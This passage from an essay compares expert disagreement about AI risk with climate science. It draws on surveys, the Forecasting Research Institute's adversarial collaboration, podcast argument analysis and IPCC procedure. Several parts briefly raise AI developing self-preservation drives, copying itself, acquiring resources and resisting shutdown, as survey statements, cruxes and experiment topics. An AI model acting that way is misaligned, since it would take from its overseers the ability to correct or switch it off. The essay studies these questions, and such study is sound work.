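| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
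| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

Field gives the first figure as 78% in his summary and 77% in his results.

Respondents who thought the risks were overstated also tended to think that AIs will be tools and that we can turn them off, and to want AGI sooner. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. Those who believed AIs would have drives for self-preservation tended to be concerned about catastrophe, and he calls this the view of AI as an uncontrollable agent.

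These clusters are patterns in the answers. Field didn't sort the respondents into two camps, and many must hold a mixture of the two views. Someone can think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and also that those risks are overstated. Since 77% agreed with the first statement and 43% with the second, at least a fifth agreed with both, assuming the same people answered both.

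The sample was also small, particularly the group of safety researchers, who had the most distinctive views. Each of their nine averages is a whole number divided by 7 (4.71 is 33 divided by 7), so the group probably had seven people. Most of them had been on the same Cambridge programme as Field.

Field also asked how well people knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that most goals give a system reason to seek power and survival, since it can achieve little if switched off. Only 21% knew the term fairly well or well, while 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Field's summary gives 21% as the share who had "heard of" the term, which is too low, because others had heard of it or knew a little about it.

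### Does knowing the theory make people worry?

Experts who knew AI safety terms were more worried about the risks. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. If he is right, explaining the research better would persuade more experts that the risks are serious.

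The link could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Practising astrologers know more astrological terms than astronomers do, but that isn't why astronomers doubt astrology. AI safety, unlike astrology, has laboratory experiments behind it, but a correlation between vocabulary and belief would look the same in both fields. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that the risks are overstated was also weak, at −0.23, so differences in one account for about 5% of the variation in the other.

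Experts can also know an idea without being familiar with the term for it. Only a fifth of the respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well, but half agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation, which is most of what the term means.

In a small experiment, Field gave each respondent one of four short texts at random. Three warned about technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly after reading, but the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. A few pages of reading are a weak test of whether years of unfamiliarity matter, and only 87 people got past that part of the survey.

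A public event at Harvard in March 2026 had a larger effect. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, reports that the average estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar outcome rose from 50.5% to 56.9% among 89 members of the self-selected audience.

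| How much people had heard about the arguments before | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One person had heard nothing at all.)

The newcomers' views changed most, and hearing the arguments raised their concern, which supports Field to a degree. But Field's reading predicts that people who already knew the arguments would start out more worried than the newcomers, and they did not. After the event they were somewhat less worried. Only two experts (20%) lowered their estimates, so that row shows at most that the event did not raise the experts' estimates.

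Only one side had a speaker, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with him. Newcomers might have moved as far in the other direction after a talk by a sceptic. Nobody asked the audience again months later to see whether the change had lasted.

The newcomers also became more confident in their own estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found something similar in his study of nuclear missile guidance, *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). The engineers and scientists who produced the accuracy figures had doubts because they knew how many assumptions the figures rested on. People who were committed to the missile programme but only used the figures were the most certain. Outsiders who distrusted the programme were also highly uncertain. MacKenzie called this the **certainty trough**, because uncertainty dips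 in the middle when plotted against distance from the work.

No survey has properly tested whether the certainty trough applies to AI. If it does, the most confident claims that AI is or isn't dangerous will tend to come from people one step removed from the research, such as executives, investors and committed campaigners. A minister who treats confidence as a sign of knowledge would then trust them over the researchers.

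### Eight weeks of argument

Field's respondents read for a few minutes and the Harvard audience listened for an hour, but the Forecasting Research Institute tested what happens when people argue for much longer. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the views of specialists and superforecasters changed little after four months of discussion in the institute's 2022 tournament. In April and May 2023 the institute tried a smaller and more intensive format, an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) gives the full account.

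The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The worried participants were all specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks both groups read background material, wrote forecasts with their reasons, and argued online and in video calls. They also summarised one another's arguments well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median worried participant.

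They were estimating the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined this as extinction, or a collapse that for a million years keeps the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year. The definition excluded a future in which people survive permanently under the control of machines, which the AI Impacts survey would count.

The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Even these changes overstate the effect of the arguments, because three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to new attention to AI risk from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4. At the end, the two medians still differed by a factor of more than 160.

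Participants also looked for **cruxes**, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a fairly good crux with a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer will be yes. A yes would raise her estimate to 3.37%, and a no would lower it to 0.41%. Weighted by their probabilities, these two estimates must average to her current one (0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%), because if she expected her estimate to rise, she should already have raised it. Even a yes would leave her far below 25%.

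The best shared crux was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. AI's effect on the economy in the next few years, though often debated, was a weak crux.

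#### What divided the two groups

The two groups differed in their headline forecasts but agreed more closely on other questions. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including a halving of the population and very low wellbeing, the worried group's median forecast was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%.

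Much of their disagreement was about timing. The median answer for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics. The two groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be even for advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to the danger.

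The two groups approached these questions from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group began from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived, and expected AI more intelligent than humans to be as dangerous to us.

The sceptics also distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. An argument with five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has only a 33% chance of holding at every step. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* pointed out that the worried group thought *avoiding* extinction required many things to go right. If survival takes five things, each 80% likely given the ones before, the chance of disaster is 67%. So the estimate depends a lot on which outcome a person regards as normal and which as needing an explanation.

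A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann helps to explain why so much discussion barely changed the participants' views. As *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises it, perfectly rational people cannot go on disagreeing if they start from the same beliefs, know one another's estimates, and know that they all reason well. The participants knew one another's estimates, so they must have started from different beliefs, doubted one another's judgement, or reasoned less than perfectly. The first two explanations fit what they said. For each group, one of the most informative cruxes was whether its own peers would change their minds.

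Small shifts in belief are common in this kind of exercise. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, which covers other subjects, about 34% of participating scholars reported a change in belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. The AI participants were also harder to persuade than most, because the institute had picked people who disagreed strongly. Their 22 answers show where the extremes disagree, and most AI researchers fall in between.

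### The arguments people make in public

Koçak and colleagues studied a much larger set of arguments without bringing anyone together. They used several AI models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, with the premises behind each, from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview show. The models then paired each optimistic argument about a risk with each pessimistic one by a different speaker. When the two arguments actually contradicted each other, the models looked for the root of the disagreement, meaning a difference that would remain if the speakers settled everything else.

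| Debate | Opposed pairs that really conflict | Roots about causes | Roots about forecasts | Roots about present facts | Roots about values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 82% | 40% | 26% | 19% | 11% |
| Jobs | 37% | 38% | 48% | 8% | 7% |
| Human relationships | 26% | 42% | 11% | 7% | 33% |

Most of the remaining roots of disagreement were about definitions. Claims about present facts made up more than a third of all the premises in these debates, but they were seldom the source of disagreement.

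Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI's abilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who thinks the dangers are overstated, expects AI to improve gradually and people to develop countermeasures, as they have for earlier technologies. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can keep a superintelligent AI under control forever, answers that after an existential disaster there would be no second chance to develop them.

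Values played a larger role in the debate about relationships. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes AI companions, pointed to evidence that they reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute her measurements, but he doubted that comfort from a machine counts as what people want from one another. More measurements of loneliness wouldn't resolve that doubt. The debate was small, so the larger role of values could be due to chance.

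Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, so the models probably recorded what guests said fairly accurately. The reviewers didn't check the harder step of identifying the source of a disagreement. Podcast guests are also not a sample of researchers. Speakers often leave their values unstated, so the models had to infer 42.5% of the value premises and may have missed some conflicts over values.

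The design also leaves out disagreement over which risk matters most. Koçak and colleagues compared optimists and pessimists about the same risk, not people who put extinction first with people who put discrimination first, so their finding that values play a small part in the debate over existential risk can't be extended to this disagreement.

### What evidence could settle

Most of the adversarial collaboration's questions should have answers by 2030, and the institute will then know which group predicted the near future better. It doesn't claim to know how much that should count in judging the same people's forecasts for 2100. Someone can be right about the next version of a technology and wrong about its effects decades later. Results on FrontierMath have already shown that a panel can be mostly wrong within about a year.

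Experiments can narrow disputes about causes, though one experiment may convince only one side. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their minds more than theory would. The worried group most wanted to know whether research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what people want, was succeeding. A laboratory could shift the sceptics by showing that a model seeks power, yet teach the worried group nothing new. The sceptics answered in spring 2023, before the AI incidents of 2026, and might answer differently now.

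No observation can settle the probability of extinction itself, which was Khlaaf's objection to such numbers. Evidence can only help answer questions about the steps towards extinction, such as whether systems resist being switched off.

Evidence can't settle disputes about values. These include how to weigh present harm against future harm and, in the Delphi team's judgement, most of the disagreement over who is responsible for dealing with the risks. Koçak and colleagues warn that disputes that are now about forecasts and causes could become conflicts of identity, and people who see their position on AI as part of who they are will be much harder to persuade with an experiment. That had not happened to everyone in the adversarial collaboration, where one sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

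## Comparing AI with climate science claim by claim

The 97% figure for climate science is about warming that has already happened, while AI researchers' median of 10% for extinction or a similar outcome is a guess about the future. Comparing the two exaggerates how much more divided AI researchers are. Climate scientists also disagree about forecasts, and economists disagree about the cost of the damage.

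| Kind of claim | Climate science | AI |
|---|---|---|
| A harm has happened | People probably caused 0.8 to 1.3 °C of warming by 2010–2019 | A public database lists 233 AI incidents for 2024, but nobody knows the total |
| A given push has an effect of a given size | Doubling carbon dioxide probably warms the planet by 2.5 to 4 °C | No agreed range exists for what a given increase in computing will enable |
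| Something will happen by a given date | IPCC authors' median forecast is 2.7 °C of warming by 2100 | If AGI comes this century, the median expert gives a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065 |
| The harm will be this bad | In 1994, experts put the cost of 3 °C at anything from 0% to 21% of world output | A quarter of researchers put extinction or similar at 1% or less, and a quarter at 25% or more |
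| One harm matters more than another | Economists recommend discounting future costs by 0% to 10% a year | The leading risk is among the top three concerns of 26.8% of a specialist panel |
| Someone should act | 74% of climate economists want immediate and drastic action | 72% of researchers want a higher priority for safety research, but they split evenly between slower and faster AI progress |

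### Harm that has already happened

Climate scientists can divide the observed warming among its causes. *Climate Change 2021*, the IPCC's summary for policymakers (Allan, Arias et al., 2021), estimates that greenhouse gases probably warmed the planet by 1.0 to 2.0 °C between 1850–1900 and 2010–2019. Other human influences, mainly pollution particles that reflect sunlight, cooled it by up to 0.8 °C. The sun and volcanoes changed the temperature by at most 0.1 °C in either direction, and natural variability by at most 0.2 °C.

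Climate scientists' confidence varies with the harm. The IPCC divides the inhabited world into 45 regions, and hot extremes have increased in 41 of them since the 1950s. Heavy rain has increased in 19, and 18 others have too little data or research to judge. Droughts that affect crops and ecosystems have increased in 12 regions and decreased in one, and the evidence conflicts in 28. The panel also has low confidence in any long-term trend in the total number of tropical cyclones.

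Evidence about AI harms is closer to the evidence on drought than to that on heat. Researchers know that criminals use AI for fraud but can't say how much AI-enabled fraud there is. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 AI incidents in 2024, 56% more than the year before, using a database that people compile from public reports. The rise could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more interest from journalists.

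A single harm is often easier to trace to AI than to climate change. If a thief clones someone's voice to steal money, investigators may be able to show that AI was involved, whereas linking one heatwave to greenhouse gases takes climate models. But the thief might have stolen the money without AI, so even a well-documented case doesn't show how much harm AI added.

### Warming from doubled carbon dioxide

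**Climate sensitivity** is how much the planet would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. In July 1979 nine scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, to assess it for the White House science office. Their report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, estimated it at "near 3°C with a probable error of ±1.5°C", a range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C.

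They reasoned from physics. Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 4 extra watts of heat per square metre, and they trusted this figure to within 25% because laboratory and satellite measurements supported the method. Warmer air then holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. They looked for effects that might cancel the warming, such as more low cloud, but found none strong enough.

The planet stops warming once it sends the extra heat back to space, so a simple formula gives the result:

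warming = extra heat trapped ÷ extra heat sent to space per degree of warming

With 4 watts trapped and 1.33 watts sent back per degree, the warming is 3 °C. If the amount sent back per degree is a quarter lower, the warming is 4 °C, and if it is a quarter higher, 2.4 °C. The same size of error therefore adds 1 °C in one direction but removes only 0.6 °C in the other, which helps explain why scientists have found very high sensitivities hard to rule out.

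The range barely changed for 40 years. In 2013 the IPCC still gave 1.5–4.5 °C, now with at least a 66% chance that the true value lay inside. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) narrowed the 66% range to 2.6–3.9 °C by combining three largely independent kinds of evidence: the physics of feedbacks such as clouds, the warming since the nineteenth century, and ancient climates. A sensitivity below 2 °C is hard to reconcile with any of the three, and how much the Earth cooled in the last ice age is strong evidence against one above 4.5 °C. Under different assumptions, the range stayed within 2.3–4.5 °C.

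The IPCC's 2021 best estimate was 3 °C, the same as Charney's, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. Climate scientists agree on a range but still argue about where in it the answer lies. Satellites show that the gap between the heat Earth absorbs and the heat it gives off is widening faster than most models predict. *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint* (Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues, 2025) found that, among 37 models, those with low sensitivity fail to reproduce this trend. CICERO, a climate research centre in Oslo, concludes from this that the lower half of the IPCC's range is less likely.

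By contrast, Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen (2026) found in *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity* that models with moderate sensitivity best match the size of the heat gap. Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues argue in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates* that future warming will exceed earlier estimates. Gyuleva puts the difference at 25% for a given path of emissions, according to IntelliNews. Researchers also get different answers on how much warming has sped up, partly because they choose different periods and assume different shapes for the trend (*The kinematics of global warming*, 2026).

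The AI equivalent of climate sensitivity would be an estimate of what a system could do if developers trained it with ten times the computing power. No assessment body has published a range for this. People instead quote forecasts of when AGI will arrive, but those also depend on how much companies invest and what governments allow. They are more comparable to forecasts of the temperature in 2100, which also depend on human choices.

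### Forecasts that depend on human choices

Charney's group refused to forecast emissions because it did not consider itself competent to predict human society. The IPCC still doesn't forecast them, and instead calculates the warming for several emissions scenarios without saying how likely each one is.

Wynes, Davis and colleagues, in *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts*, asked IPCC report authors for their personal forecasts and received 211 complete answers, a response rate of 23%. The median forecast was 2.7 °C of warming by 2100, and 86% expected more than 2 °C, so most respondents think that governments will miss the Paris Agreement's target. The Irish Times' *Global temperatures to rise at least 2.5 degrees this century* (2024) reports similar results from an earlier Guardian survey of IPCC experts. Almost 80% expected at least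 2.5 °C, almost half expected at least 3 °C, and only 6% expected warming to stay within 1.5 °C.

The authors agreed less about the chance of reaching 3 °C. Their median estimate was 50%, but it was 60% among those who study the effects of climate change and 40% among those who study ways to limit it. The difference was statistically significant, though the two groups' temperature forecasts did not clearly differ.

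AI researchers gave dates decades apart for machines doing all tasks and all occupations, and the IPCC authors' answers were also inconsistent. Their median year for net zero carbon dioxide emissions was 2075, which in the IPCC's own scenarios usually goes with less than 2 °C of warming, yet most expected more warming than that. Wynes and colleagues suggest several explanations, including doubts about the scenarios and confusion over the questions. Such inconsistency occurs outside AI too, and may be normal when experts must quickly estimate numbers for the distant future.

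Authors also tended to assume that their colleagues thought as they did. The correlation between an author's own warming forecast and their guess at the average forecast was 0.62. Those with extreme views believed they were closer to the middle than they were. In either field, then, one expert's word is not a reliable guide to what the others think.

For AI, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050. The dates with 25% and 75% chances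 are 2039 and 2065.

Climate scientists disagree much less in their forecasts than AI experts do. IPCC authors disagree about whether warming will pass 3 °C, but few expect it to stay below 2 °C. AI experts disagree about whether AGI will arrive in the 2030s, in the 2060s, or not at all this century.

### How bad it will be, and what to do

Some of the worst possible effects of warming depend on tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly. One example is the collapse of the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north. In 2021 the IPCC had only medium confidence that no abrupt collapse would happen before 2100. It also found limited evidence that people had contributed to the loss of ice from Antarctica. These questions are closer to loss of control over AI than the warming trend is, because scientists can describe how such a collapse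 might happen but have never observed one.

Damage estimates have varied even more. For *Expert Opinion on Climatic Change* (1994), the economist William Nordhaus asked 19 specialists, about half of them economists, what 3 °C of warming by 2090 would cost. Their best guesses ran from nothing to 21% of world output, and the natural scientists' estimates were 20 to 30 times those of the mainstream economists. The survey is old and small, but the disagreement resembles the one over AI, much of which comes from different assumptions about society's ability to adapt.

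Economists also disagree about how much a future loss should count today. They use a discount rate, which reduces the value of a loss for each year until it occurs. A $100 billion loss a century from now counts as $37 billion today at a rate of 1% a year, and as $5.2 billion at 3%. For *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Moritz Drupp and colleagues surveyed more than 200 economists, whose recommended rates ran from 0% to 10%. More than 90% could accept some rate between 1% and 3%, but the loss counts for about seven times as much at 1% as at 3%.

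A similar choice affects the ranking of AI risks, but surveys of AI researchers haven't separated people who give the future less weight from people who doubt that extinction is likely. Surveys could separate the two groups by asking about the weight directly, as the economists' survey did.

The level of agreement on remedies looks similar in the two fields. In *Gauging Economic Consensus on Climate Change* (2021), Peter Howard and Derek Sylvan surveyed 738 economists who had published on climate, and 74% said that immediate and drastic action was necessary. That is close to the 72% of AI researchers who want society to give safety research a higher priority, although drastic action is a much stronger demand than more research.

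Experts in both fields agree less about specific remedies. AI researchers disagree about regulating models by the computing power used to train them. In climate science, an example is the use of machines and forests to remove carbon dioxide from the air. *Carbon removal experts* (Hiar 2024) reports that specialists expect the technology to grow fast but not enough to reach net zero, and say that it could discourage cuts in emissions. The median IPCC author expected removal of 5 billion tonnes a year by 2050, the bottom of the range that the Paris targets probably require.

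Damon Matthews, an IPCC author who worked on the survey of IPCC authors, says on the Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability website that climate scientists understand climate systems and energy transitions, but that policy and social change will determine how fast emissions fall. The same limit applies to machine learning experts.

### What climate science has that AI research lacks

Climate science has a physical theory that let Charney's group calculate the heat that extra carbon dioxide would trap without waiting to observe the warming. AI researchers have scaling laws, which predict how much better a model will get at its training task when developers add computing power and data. Those laws don't predict which new abilities will appear or what criminals, employers or armies will do with them.

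**Long records.** Thermometer records good enough to estimate the global temperature go back to 1850. Tree rings, ice and sediments let scientists compare recent warming with the past 2,000 years, and carbon dioxide levels with the past 2 million years. General-purpose AI came into wide use only after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the tests that measure its abilities often become too easy within a year or two.

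**Ways of tracing effects to causes.** Climate scientists run their models twice, once with human influences and once with only the sun and volcanoes, and the observed warming matches the first run. Economists can't observe the same economy without AI, so they estimate its effect on employment by comparing workers in more and less exposed jobs. Results so far are mixed.

AI researchers can run thousands of trials on the same model and change one condition at a time, an advantage over climate scientists, who have only one Earth to study. These experiments can show whether a system resists being switched off in a given setting. But they can't show how a whole society would respond, and most forecasts of catastrophe depend on that.

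Carbon dioxide absorbs heat exactly as it did in 1979, so 40 years of studies could all add to knowledge of the same quantity. AI systems, by contrast, change quickly. METR measures the longest software task that a system completes in 80% of attempts, with length defined as the time a human expert would need. The best result was 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute began its survey on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a newer model.

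*Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (2025) finds that if climate sensitivity is high, even 80 more years of observations will not pin it down. Charney's group suspected that the oceans would absorb heat and delay the warming by decades, so the world might get no warning until large changes were inevitable. Verner Suomi wrote in the foreword to the group's report that a "wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late". People who worry about AI make a similar argument, but they have no measured quantity like the 4 watts to support it.

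### How earlier forecasts turned out

Climate models have existed long enough to test against what happened. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared 17 projections published since 1970 with temperatures up to 2017. Ten matched the observed warming, four projected too much and three too little.

A climate projection can be wrong because the model's physics is wrong or because the modellers misjudged future emissions. To separate these errors, Hausfather and colleagues divided each model's projected warming by the change in forcing it assumed, where forcing is the extra heat trapped because of human activity. Suppose a model projected 1.0 °C of warming from 2.0 watts per square metre of forcing, and the world then warmed by 0.7 °C after only 1.4 watts. The projection was too high, but the physics was right, because both ratios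 are 0.5 °C per watt per square metre. On this test, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with the observations.

The result is impressive for models from the 1970s and 1980s, though the test was fairly lenient. A projection passed if its difference from the observations could plausibly be zero, which is easier when the measurements are uncertain. Some of the 17 projections were not independent, because they were different scenarios from one model, such as the three that James Hansen's NASA team published in 1988.

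The models have also done well with temperature, but not with everything they simulate. In a study reported in Live Science's *Earth's energy imbalance is much more extreme than climate models show*, 15 current models underestimated how much sunlight Earth absorbed, particularly between 2010 and 2024.

AI experts' recent forecasts of AI progress have been too low. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best score to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute had already found that specialists and superforecasters underestimated progress on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY tests.

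The spring 2026 survey shows the same error. The median expert forecast that the best 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and METR's result in May was already within 20 minutes of that. The panel's forecasts for the FrontierMath problems had also been far too cautious.

The programming result is weaker evidence than it seems from the percentages. One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's 33% meant five correct answers. The models before it had solved one each, though not always the same one, and together they had solved three. Benchmarks also measure ability rather than harm, so people who underestimate test scores have not necessarily underestimated the danger.

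Experts have also overestimated how fast AI would progress. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Because experts have erred in both directions, recent results are a reason to make forecasts of AI's abilities earlier and less certain, but not to assume that the fastest forecast is right.

Nobody has yet tested AI forecasts the way Hausfather's team tested climate models. Such a test would separate errors about how much computing power companies would buy from errors about what systems could do with it. If forecasters were wrong mainly about investment, they could understand the technology better than their record suggests.

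### Whether nuclear war or pandemics make a better comparison

Some people who worry about AI reject the climate comparison. The 2023 statement on extinction named pandemics and nuclear war instead, and there is a good case for that choice. Climate change comes mainly from emissions that build up steadily and that scientists can measure. The most feared AI disasters are more like a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, which could come suddenly, through an attack or a mistake, so waiting for a trend to emerge would be pointless.

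The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament asked about all three risks, so its results show whether experts on the other two agree more closely. The figures are median probabilities by 2100, and each specialist figure comes from people who work on that risk.

| Event | Superforecasters | Specialists | Specialists' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill at least 10% of humanity | 4% | 8% | 2 |
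| AI kills at least 10% of humanity | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| An engineered pathogen causes extinction | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |

The two groups differ by about as much over extinction from nuclear weapons as over extinction from AI, and by far more over engineered pathogens. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945 and physicists understand them thoroughly, but no one can predict from physics whether leaders will use them. Disagreement about extinction from AI is therefore normal for a disaster that has never happened and depends on human decisions. The disagreement is only weak evidence that AI researchers are unusually confused or that the danger is imaginary.

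The groups' forecasts were much closer for a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity than for an AI disaster of the same size. Forecasters know roughly how many nuclear warheads exist and what each one would do to a city. For AI, they have to guess both what the weapon would be and whether anyone would lose control of it.

The nuclear and pandemic comparison suits sudden catastrophes, but not most of the other harms on the AI lists. Biased decisions, lost jobs and the spread of false information are much more like emissions, in that they build up through millions of small uses and people who benefit from the technology often contribute to them. Comparing all of AI with nuclear war would also prejudge the dispute over priorities in favour of the people who put extinction first.

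## Writing an assessment that says what is agreed

A survey records what each expert thinks separately, while an assessment body is a panel that reads the research together and writes down what researchers know and how sure they are. The IPCC is the best-known example, and since 2023 three international groups have tried to write something comparable about AI.

### How the IPCC gets from papers to agreed sentences

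The IPCC assesses published research but does no research of its own. Its authors form three working groups, which cover the physical science, the effects of warming and the ways to limit it. Each group's report goes through the same steps.

1. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts. The bureau, a small group of scientists who run the working group, chooses authors from these lists. According to Hicks and Ward, it can also pick people it knows through their publications. It looks for a mix of disciplines, regions and institutions, and of women and men.
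2. The authors write a first draft. Anyone who declares relevant expertise can register to comment on it.
3. The authors revise the draft and write a short Summary for Policymakers. Experts and governments comment on both.
4. The authors prepare a final draft, and governments send written comments on the summary.
5. Government delegates meet the authors and go through the summary line by line until the countries agree on every sentence. They accept the longer report as a whole, without debating its wording.

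The IPCC's sixth assessment drew 206,478 review comments (IPCC, 2024). Of these, 78,007 were on the physical science report, about two thirds of them on its second draft. The authors must answer every comment on the first two drafts in writing. The IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and replies along with the final report, so anyone can check how the authors responded to an objection.

As Bommasani describes it, the authors meet repeatedly and argue until they can agree on a wording. They don't vote on what to write. If they can't agree, they may set out the competing interpretations side by side.

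They also grade their main findings, from "very low" to "very high" confidence. The IPCC's *Preparing Reports* explains that the grade reflects both the evidence and the agreement in the literature, which don't always match. In 2021, for example, the panel found limited evidence but medium agreement that people had contributed to the loss of Antarctic ice. Where the evidence allows a number, the authors can add one of the panel's fixed terms for likelihood, such as "very likely". Low confidence means scientists know little about a claim, not that they think it unlikely.

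Climate Service Center Germany's *IPCC AR6 made easy* explains that governments can propose changes at the approval meeting, but the authors decide whether a change is scientifically correct. A government can get a true sentence removed or softened, but it can't insert one the authors judge to be false. De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval*, argues that approval gives states a sense of owning the text. Approval also makes the text harder to dispute later. Bommasani notes that once governments have endorsed the summary, they are not supposed to reopen its content in climate negotiations.

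### What the procedure costs

The IPCC's full cycle takes five to eight years. Its authors can only use papers that journals accept by a cut-off date, one to three months before they finish the final draft. A finding that misses the date may not appear until the next report.

Agreement also tends to produce cautious text. Bommasani cites critics who say that the IPCC concentrates on quantified expected outcomes, because those are easiest to agree on, and plays down more extreme possibilities. In its 2007 sea-level projections, the panel left out future rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because scientists understood them too poorly to quantify them. Coastal planners needed to know about that possibility more than about the middle of the projected range.

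Governments can make the summary even more cautious. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that Finland wanted the latest synthesis summary to call fossil fuels the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line did not appear. The scientists had not changed their conclusions about the cause, and most of them would accept the line, but people who read only the summary would miss it. Those readers are often ministers or journalists, since the summary is the part of the report that *The Politics of Approval* traces into speeches, news coverage and negotiations.

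A similar procedure for AI would be least useful on extinction, where experts disagree most. Assessors might honestly assign low confidence to any statement about how likely extinction is, and some readers would find that reassuring.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain asked for a shared account of what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses. Yoshua Bengio chairs the resulting report, which came out in an interim version in 2024 and in full editions in January 2025 and February 2026.

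The second edition has a writing team of more than 30 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists review early drafts of its chapters. The combined draft then goes to a panel of advisers nominated by governments and international organisations, and to senior researchers, civil society groups and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The writers incorporate comments "where appropriate" but, unlike the IPCC, don't promise a written answer to each one.

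The contributors come from several of the camps in the debate. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who fears that AI could cause human extinction; Arvind Narayanan, who regards AI as normal technology; and Thomas Dietterich, who refused to take part in the AI Impacts survey. When people who disagree this much help to shape a text, the findings they let stand are better evidence than those of a like-minded group.

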